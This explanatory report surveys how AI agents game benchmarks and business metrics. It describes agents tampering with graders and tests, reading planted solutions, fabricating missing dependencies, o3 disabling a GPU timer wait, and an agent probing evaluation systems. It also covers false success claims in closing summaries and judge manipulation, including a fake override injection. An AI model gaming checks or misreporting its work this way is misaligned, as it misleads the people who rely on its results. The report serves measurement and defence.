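A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it on a task. Whoever builds the harness can also leak the answers, even if the model does nothing improper. After finding several cases on its leaderboard, the Terminal-Bench team began to distinguish "reward hacking", where a model exploits a loophole, from "cheating", where a submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

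Terminal-Bench removed QuantFlow's submission, Pilot, because its setup had uploaded each task's folder of tests for the agent to see. QuantFlow said this was an accident from adapting its internal testing code. Terminal-Bench also removed OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, because it had encrypted solutions stored inside the program, and OpenBlock apologized publicly. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench set the score of those runs to zero but did not remove the submission.

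A leaderboard doesn't show who was responsible, because the same kind of inflated score appears in all of these cases. The transcript may not show it either. If the transcript shows an agent reading a folder of tests, a reviewer still needs to know who put the folder there.

Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, tests model judges on a collection of 1,000 runs from Terminal-Bench 2. Most of the runs came from DebugML, which produced the audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. In the collection, 469 runs are labeled as harness-level cheating, 373 as task-level reward hacking, and 154 as clean. These figures don't indicate how common gaming is, because the collection exists to give judges examples to detect. They do show that a judge trained only to look for a misbehaving model could miss a large group of false passes.

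### Eight flaws in benchmark design

Wang and colleagues sorted the flaws behind known cases of gaming into eight classes and turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers. The examples below come from their audit of ten benchmarks.

| Flaw | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and grader share an environment | On SWE-bench Verified, a configuration file in the agent's patch can load with the tests and change every result to a pass | Tampering |
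| The answers come with the test | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers | Leakage |
| The grader runs the agent's output as code | On AgentBench, an answer can contain code that rewrites the comparison used to judge it | Tampering |
| A model judge can mistake the answer for instructions | WebArena pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt, so the answer can tell the judge to mark it correct | Tampering |
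| The grader matches text too loosely | On some WebArena tasks, one long list of numbers that also includes "yes" and "no" counts as correct | Omission |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench does not record a failure when a badly formed submission crashes the scoring program | Omission |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can change | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance | Tampering |
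| The agent has unnecessary permissions | One AgentBench container has administrator rights and can control the machine that hosts it | Makes the other flaws worse |

An agent can also tamper without altering the tests or the score. *The Verification Horizon* lists changes to time limits, the number of retries and which tests run.

To find such flaws automatically, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through a benchmark's source code. BenchJack maps where the tested agent's output enters the grader, looks for the eight flaws, and then writes an exploit that aims for the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official program and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

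BenchJack found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task. The exploit worked only on its database questions.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. BenchJack found fewer cases of a shared environment than of some other flaws, but one such case could expose a whole benchmark. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit depended on a shared environment, on trust in output that the agent could change, or both.

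These results measure how exposed the benchmarks are to gaming. The near-perfect scores show that a high score alone can't rule out gaming, but they don't show that published results on these benchmarks are mostly false. BenchJack had the grader's source code and an instruction to attack it, while an ordinary agent usually has neither.

### Why some benchmarks resisted repair

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had written. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits in the patched benchmarks, and the share of tasks it could game fell by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

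SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching. Wang and colleagues blame designs in which the agent's work and the grader run in the same process, as a single program with shared memory. To test a bug fix, for example, the test program has to load the agent's code, which can then change other parts of the program, including the part that records whether a test passed. Maintainers can ban one suspicious configuration file, but the agent could put the same instructions in any other file that the tests load. A lasting fix requires redesigning the benchmark so that a separate program, which the agent's code cannot alter, decides whether a test passed.

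The class of flaw does not fully predict which benchmarks can be repaired, because SWE-Bench Pro also had a shared environment. A figure of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The same tool, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the repairing, so a stronger attacker might still find one.

### When the score is a machine-learning metric

When an agent trains a machine-learning model, its score is usually one number, such as the share of test examples the model classifies correctly. The program that calculates this number is often in the agent's working folder, along with the test examples. The agent can raise the number by changing the program, which is tampering, or by letting the model learn from the test examples, which is leakage.

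Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tried both routes in *RewardHackingAgents*, using three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They first ran scripted attacks under four levels of protection, with 120 runs at each level for each of two language models. The results were the same for both models.

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
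|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A trusted outside copy of the grader calculates the score | 0% | 100% |
| The training program cannot read the test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

If only the grader is protected, the score is calculated correctly but can still mislead. A model that has learned its test examples can score very well and then fail on new data. Leakage is therefore more harmful in model training than in bug fixing, where a copied fix still repairs the bug.

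Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with no script, asking them only to improve the metric. These agents changed the evaluation code in half of the runs. The logs showed no agent reading the test data during training, but they could miss files read by separately launched programs. The 50% rate was the same for both language models, and the runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have changed the code every time and the other never. In that case, the rate would reflect the mix of designs more than any general tendency. The language models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

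Protecting the grader made these unscripted runs about 25–31% slower at the median. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2% to the running time.

### What isolation stops

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a good test of whether proper isolation would solve the problem. Dan and colleagues removed later commits from the project's history and blocked all network access except to the model. They also graded each agent's patch in a fresh container, so that nothing else the agent had changed could affect the result.

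Closing the network stopped agents from looking up fixes. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those runs downloaded the project that the task came from. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software library as traffic to the model, but the harness blocked that too.

The fresh container caught a different kind of gaming. Closing the network had stopped one shortcut, but it also kept some agents from downloading a library their code needed. Some of them made a fake one or altered the stored copy, outside the patch. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and an open model called Inkling also forged a library. All of these runs passed in the agent's own container and failed in the fresh one.

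Stronger defenses seem to work elsewhere too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes attempted attacks on the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1. Attacks on the test program, the score file and the agent's output files all failed, except for one bypass involving Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. BenchJack had been able to game nearly every task in the Terminal-Bench version it audited, although the two attacks are not directly comparable.

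### What isolation leaves open

A model can still remember a fix it saw in training when the network is closed. The public fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are all older than the models Dan and colleagues tested. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks under the locked conditions, and some of those solutions may have come from memory.

A fresh container also cannot catch tampering inside the patch, because the grader has to apply the patch to test it. The configuration file that changes SWE-bench Verified's results would be copied into the fresh container with the rest of the patch unless the grader removed it. Dan and colleagues therefore check patches separately for signs of tampering, such as a large new folder that imitates a missing library.

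Even in a fully sealed container, an agent can still get full marks for a wrong fix if the tests are weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability* reports wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2. One was supposed to rewrite database-style queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments in general but rejected only the two in the tests. The 23 tasks are those where a wrong fix could pass, so the figure is not the share of passes that are false.

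Some tasks can't be done without internet access. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to work out a player's moves from a YouTube video. In one run, GPT-5.4 searched a site about fast game playthroughs for the solution. Even for ordinary bug fixes, Poolside found it hard to block GitHub, because the setup and grading programs needed it to install libraries, and agents had good reasons to read those libraries' source code. Programmers look things up all the time, so a score from a container without internet access is also a weaker measure of how an agent would perform in normal use.

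Finally, fixing a benchmark helps only those who use the fixed version. The Center for AI Safety, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, warns that its patches apply to its own version of the benchmark, and that the official containers distributed through Harbor may still have the old flaws. Two companies can therefore both report scores on "SWE-Bench Pro" when only one has fixed the flaws.

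## Can ratings, model judges, agents' own reports and business figures be gamed?

Much of the work that companies want agents to do, such as refunding a flight or writing a research summary, has no test suite. Companies can instead ask a language model or the customer to rate the work, trust the agent's closing message, or count something the business already tracks, such as resolved tickets. Any of these scores can rise without the agent meeting the goal.

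### How formatting, length and tone sway model judges

Model judges are cheap and can grade qualities that a unit test can't, such as whether an explanation is clear. But wording also affects their scores. Researchers measure this effect by changing only the wording and checking whether the score changes.

Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which the judge chose the plain answer from the share in which it chose the formatted one. A result of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the formatted answer always won. A second test used the same formula to compare answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long.

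| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Length affected the judges less consistently. All five also preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one in at least 88% of cases, so even those that favored padding usually detected missing content. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

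A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, may stop judges from rewarding length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that six judges tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with typical rank correlations of 0.60–0.74. However, one of the two models that wrote the answers used 2.3 times as many characters as the other, and their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The paper attributes the correlation to longer answers to the same question usually covering more of the rubric. The similar averages don't rule out a bonus for length, because the shorter answers may have been better and the bonus could have hidden that.

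Tone can also affect judges' scores. In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 research papers, with the same evidence and claims. Six judges reviewed each version separately, and each judge scored the confident version higher between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. The largest ratio was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8% only in their cautious form.

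Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six judges scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. If the bias carries over from research papers to agents' work, an agent that is open about its doubts will score lower than one that hides them.

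A model judge with a strong bias can still do well on a benchmark if the bias usually points to the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images and tend to favor whichever looks more informative. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of cases where the more informative answer was wrong to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. Training an agent to score well with such a judge would tend to produce more of these cases, so the judge's benchmark accuracy would no longer apply.

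### When the judge takes the agent's word

Model judges often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so the agent's account of its work can affect its score. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 runs of agents using websites by rewriting the reasoning and leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one run, the agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30, but it clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, failed the run because of the wrong date. When the rewritten reasoning included a claim that the site had confirmed the correct date, the same judge passed the run.

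Invented progress like this added 20–30 percentage points to the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed. Changing only the style of the reasoning, such as by making the agent sound more competent, added 5–10 points. When the researchers warned the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning, the effect of invented progress fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But judges that were harder to fool often failed more of the runs that had succeeded.

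Agents also make false claims without anyone rewriting their reasoning. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of the company's systems. The paper calls a failed run a false success if the agent claims in its last message that it completed the task.

Five model judges struggled to tell false successes from real ones. Advani measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts, or when given the full task specification. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges rated a run 0.27–0.36 higher for completion if it contained phrases claiming success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies,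 trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, scored 0.83 on new tasks, so the conversations did contain usable clues. One of these was confident wording, which the judges treated as evidence of success.

An agent can also order the judge to mark its answer correct, which WebArena's design allows. Current models may be good at ignoring such crude orders. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) put a fake system override demanding a $500 travel credit in a customer's message to an airline's service agent, and no agent issued the credit in 144 attempts. But that experiment tested service agents rather than judges, and in the same benchmark a polite request could work where an order had failed.

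### What a satisfied user shows

In the polite version, a man asked the airline to refund his sister's booking as a family exception. The request was ineligible, but the agents issued the refund in 34 of 36 attempts. He would probably have rated those agents highly, even though they broke the airline's rules. A satisfaction score measures whether the customer is pleased, which may not be what the business wanted from the agent.

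Ratings can do more damage when developers train a model on them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Before release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because users tend to like a model that agrees with them.

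People also approve work that looks right but is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models before and after a common form of training that rewards answers people are likely to approve. Evaluators had 3–10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were much weaker than current ones. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but busy reviewers often have only a few minutes too.

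### What agents leave out of their own reports

A person who hands a task to an agent may read only its closing message. In Advani's data, the agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. In telecom, the simulated customer could also act and check whether a fix had worked. An independent check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with this arrangement, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference. The share also varied between models, from 13% to 79% of all failures.

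Even a truthful message from an agent can leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the software's log of every tool call with the plan the agent writes beforehand and the summary it writes afterwards, which they call the "narrative layer".

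They used a language model to split each summary into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions. Many of these omissions are unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. They then gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The lists scored an average of 0.20 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both omissions and wrong guesses.

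Some summaries claimed a result that the agent had never checked. One stated that all tests passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Another claimed that the agent had created a pull request, although the log contained no command to create one.

In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the summaries left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. A reviewer therefore can't use a summary's completeness to decide which work needs checking.

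Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether summaries drift towards the plan when the agent does something else. They turned the plan P, the log L and the summary R into sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two records share in the same order, even if other steps come between them. They defined two measures:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

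where |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the summary. For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, and its summary lists all three steps. Divergence is 1/3, and repair is (3 − 2)/3, also 1/3. A positive repair value means that the summary matches the plan better than it matches the log.

The median repair value was zero, but repair tended to rise with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that summaries follow the work when the agent keeps to its plan, but lean towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

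The formulas partly guarantee this correlation, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the log contains every planned step in order, no summary can match the plan better than it matches the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P|/|R|, so its upper limit rises with divergence. Comparing these summaries with randomly generated ones of the same length would show how much of the drift is real.

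The study also reports an unreliable figure for false claims. A language model judged that the log did not support 35.3% of the claims. When a person checked 99 of the model's verdicts, the two agreed on only 56%, and most of the model's errors favored the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.

### Setups that pass with an invented dependency

Other success figures come from the software that runs the agent. Some agents specialize in setting up a project so that people can run it, including installing the packages its code needs (its dependencies). These systems often treat passing tests as proof that the setup works.

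*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) examines what agents do when they can't set up a project honestly. Its small test projects need a package the agent can't get, for example because it is on a company server the agent can't reach. As in ImpossibleBench, no honest run can pass, so an agent that passes must have written a fake package or changed the tests. A control project could be set up honestly.

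Matter ran the model Qwen3.5-Plus in two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. In each system, the tests passed in 15 of 16 runs on the impossible projects. The agents also set up the control project in every graded run. In earlier experiments, both systems reported success when the agent had invented the package. This is partly because Repo2Run checks only that the tests load, not that they pass. SetupX uses one agent to look for faults in the finished setup and another to rule on them, but it still accepted fabricated packages.

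Telling agents not to write replacements helped only partly. In one SetupX experiment, agents fabricated the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 with it. One agent restated the rule and acknowledged that it should report a failure, but then decided that creating the package was acceptable because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

Matter then built a simpler agent to test remedies from research on reward hacking. The table shows the number of false passes in 16 runs.

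| Added to the basic agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against gaming | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with an explicit ban on replacements | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the ban, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt to stop and explain the problem | 3 | 0 |
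| The strict prompt and the tool, with the run ending once the agent reports a problem | 0 | 0 |

The last combination also eliminated false passes in SetupX, once the agent could take every action, including reporting a problem, through the same kind of tool call. In Repo2Run, the tests still passed in 13 of 16 runs. They stopped passing only when Matter replaced the system's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to make the tests pass. The reminder may have encouraged the fabrication, but the new prompt was also shorter, which may have contributed to the change. The experiment used only two impossible projects, and Matter tested the remedies in Repo2Run and SetupX with one model.

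A weak setup check can also produce false passes without any fabrication. Matter cites a comparison by SetupX's developers of two checks for missing packages. 90% of projects passed when a program only read the code, but 38% passed when the developers loaded the packages.

### Resolved tickets, fast runs and wrong refunds

Companies that sell customer-service agents often advertise the share of conversations that the agent resolves. In its 2025 help pages, Intercom counted a conversation with its agent Fin as resolved if the customer either confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. But customers also leave because they have given up, or because they believe the agent's claim that a refund is on its way.

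Advani's data give a rough idea of how much false claims could inflate such a figure. The agents completed 78% of the tasks in both the airline and retail domains. If every customer who heard the task was done left the conversation, and all the others asked for more help, the resolution rate would be 88% in both domains. Real customers may come back when the money doesn't arrive, so a company could get a more accurate figure by waiting a few weeks and subtracting the reopened cases.

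Checking the database would catch a missing refund, but not every broken rule. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed runs that ended with the correct result on tau-bench, an earlier version of the same benchmark. They counted a success as corrupt if, for example, the agent broke a company policy, invented a price or ignored what the customer asked for.

| Domain | Agent | Average time | Success rate | Success without violations |
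|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 124 seconds | 79% | 58% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 29 seconds | 61% | 27% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 29 seconds | 68% | 16% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 147 seconds | 60% | 44% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 50 seconds | 48% | 30% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 26 seconds | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi but did worse once violations were counted. Mistral was also the fastest agent in both domains, though only by a fraction of a second in retail, so a manager who judged the agents by average handling time would have chosen the one that broke the most rules.

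A GPT-5 judge identified these violations, including those by the GPT-5 agent. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94–95%, but that check could not find violations the judge had missed. Their measure also gives an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden refund, so the corrupt share doesn't measure how much harm the agents would have done.

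Speed figures can also be gamed if the agent can interfere with the timer. Graphics chips run their work separately from the main program, so an accurate timer has to wait for the chip to finish. In June 2025, METR described a run in which o3 had to write a fast program for such a chip. The program found and returned the answer that the grader had already calculated, and it turned off the step that makes the timer wait. A dashboard that showed only speed and correctness would have made this look like excellent work.

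Completion rates also don't show how serious an agent's mistakes are. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They used a language model to search the logs of simulated airline runs for serious errors. In these runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed only $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5 failed to charge another customer $50 for an extra bag.

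The airline benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so it should fail runs like these. A business that only counts refunds issued or bookings made would record these runs as completed work. Kapoor and colleagues excluded this version of the agent from their benchmark results because its prompt contained examples from the test set. The cases therefore illustrate costly errors but are not evidence of how often agents make them.

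### Reports from ordinary users

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks and simulations, but people encounter similar problems in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports into categories, which can overlap. It labeled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering, which together make up less than 10% of the collection. Overeagerness (1,566 reports) and destructive actions (622) are more common, but neither has to involve a metric.

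About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 reports (3.4%) describe severe harm. These percentages aren't rates for agents in general, because nobody knows how many agent runs the reports were drawn from. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a routine success. The reports are unverified, and the figures published in Reward Hacking in the Wild include only those with a confidence score of at least 0.9.

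Users can also report only the failures they notice. Someone who deletes a fake package after a crash may post angrily about it, but a customer who still believes a refund is coming won't know there is anything to report.

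## How often do agents game their metrics, and what changes the rate?

Unlike user reports, controlled tests can show how often agents game their metrics, but their results range from 0% to 100%, even for the same few models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on three benchmarks. The models gamed 78–100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, 23–45% of the tasks in the paper's new benchmark, and at most 2% of a set of programming puzzles from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). GLM-5.2 gamed the most tasks on the new benchmark and the fewest on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rate on one test doesn't carry over to another.

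### What the agent can exploit

Gaming rates differ partly because benchmarks give agents different opportunities to game them. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. EvilGenie lets agents hard-code answers or edit the test files, but an honest solution also passes. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench takes 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench and adds a folder named `admin`, which contains the reference solution and the grader's tests. Software records every time an agent reads or changes these files.

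The record of access is reliable, but its meaning is less clear. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder tells agents not to explore it. However, the text they print explains only what the files are for, so an agent with no other instruction might take them for reference material. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a full solution, disclosed this in its closing message and offered to redo the work without it, but the benchmark still counts the run as a hack. The benchmark misses any shortcut that doesn't involve the folder, so Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds.

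Thaman's benchmark contains less obvious shortcuts, such as the grader's answer file sitting near the task's inputs. Across 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rate of shortcut use ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Because the samples were small, the true rate for a model measured at 0% could be as high as 1.3%. When Thaman removed access to the grader's files, protected the checking scripts and verified each step, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%), so the agents could evidently do most of the work without the shortcuts.

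The rate can vary widely for a single model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reports that o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed every run. The model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have prompted the gaming. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software, so METR couldn't isolate the cause.

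### What counts as gaming, and in which runs

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, defines cheating broadly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that looked only for copied answers or altered graders would not count this run as cheating.

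The average also doesn't show how gaming is spread across scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model that always gamed one of the 25 scenarios and never gamed the others would score almost the same, at 4%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more gaming than the average suggests.

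In AISI's July 2026 study, five models each completed 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks and tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, depending on the model. Common methods included searching the web for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the model that judged the transcripts may have missed some cases. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, fewer than half of the answers described it as wrong.

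One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The agent kept looking for a way around it and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This run adds no more to the gaming rate than a single web search would, so an agent's persistence can matter as much as how often it games its metrics.

The same data can give different cheating rates depending on which runs are counted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges from Cybench, with web search and no rule against looking up answers. The models tried to cheat in 33% of the 506 runs and passed by cheating in 15%. Counting only the runs that passed, 37% involved passing by cheating.

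Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. CAISI found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition and counted failed attempts. They also point out that other evaluations may already tell agents not to cheat. Their model judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a keyword search and human review. Hamin and Edelman warn that CAISI's counts cover only what its tool detected in old data and are not absolute measures of any model's behavior.

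| Source | Models | What it counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 | Exploits found in logs by fixed rules | 0% | 13.9% |
| AISI | 5 | Attempts found by a model judge | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| Roth and colleagues, no warning | 5 | Opening the planted solution or tests | 22.7% | 47.7% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no warning | 22 | Attempts found by a judge, software and people | 0% | 65.2% |
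| Gray Swan | 20 | Any cheating, broadly defined | 0.8% | 62.8% |

The 0% in the fourth row is for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which also failed every challenge in that condition. A model can have a low gaming rate because it isn't capable enough to game the metric or because it avoids doing so.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Roth and colleagues repeated their Terminal-Bench tasks with increasingly specific instructions.

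| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid using an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read `admin` | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

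For every model except Gemini, the general warning cut the rate roughly in half and the specific bans nearly eliminated it. But writing a specific ban requires knowing about the leak, and someone who knows about a leak can usually close it. The general warning therefore better indicates how much a prompt can help with leaks that nobody has noticed. Models may also interpret an explicit ban narrowly. GLM-5.2 had already run the planted scripts when it considered the ban on reading the folder, and it reasoned that running them might still be allowed.

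On Cybench, telling agents to solve the challenges legitimately reduced the share of runs with cheating attempts from 33.0% to 18.6%. A harsher prompt, which reduced it to 8.5%, listed the forbidden actions, told the agent that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure. Because these were all introduced together, it's unclear which of them worked. The effect also varied by model. Under the milder instruction, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65% to 9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 30% to 70%. Both fell to zero under the harsher prompt.

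The milder rule against cheating hardly reduced the number of passes. The models passed 205 challenges without the rule and 204 with it, excluding Grok 4.20, which has no valid data for that rule. Passes that involved cheating fell from 75 to 30, and clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's original score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. Under the milder rule, it passed 11 challenges, 9 of them cleanly. The model had cheated on many challenges that it could probably have solved, so counting only its 2 original clean passes greatly understated its ability.

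In 2025, METR tried telling o3 to solve a research task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to game the task in most of its runs. METR tested each prompt only 20 times, on a task that o3 was already inclined to game, so the result may not apply to o3 in general. The newer models in the table above, apart from Gemini, respond much better to instructions, but none of the studies compares old and new models on the same task.

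### Harder and longer tasks

Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The gaming rate rose for all 13 models. For example, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases for the models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually.

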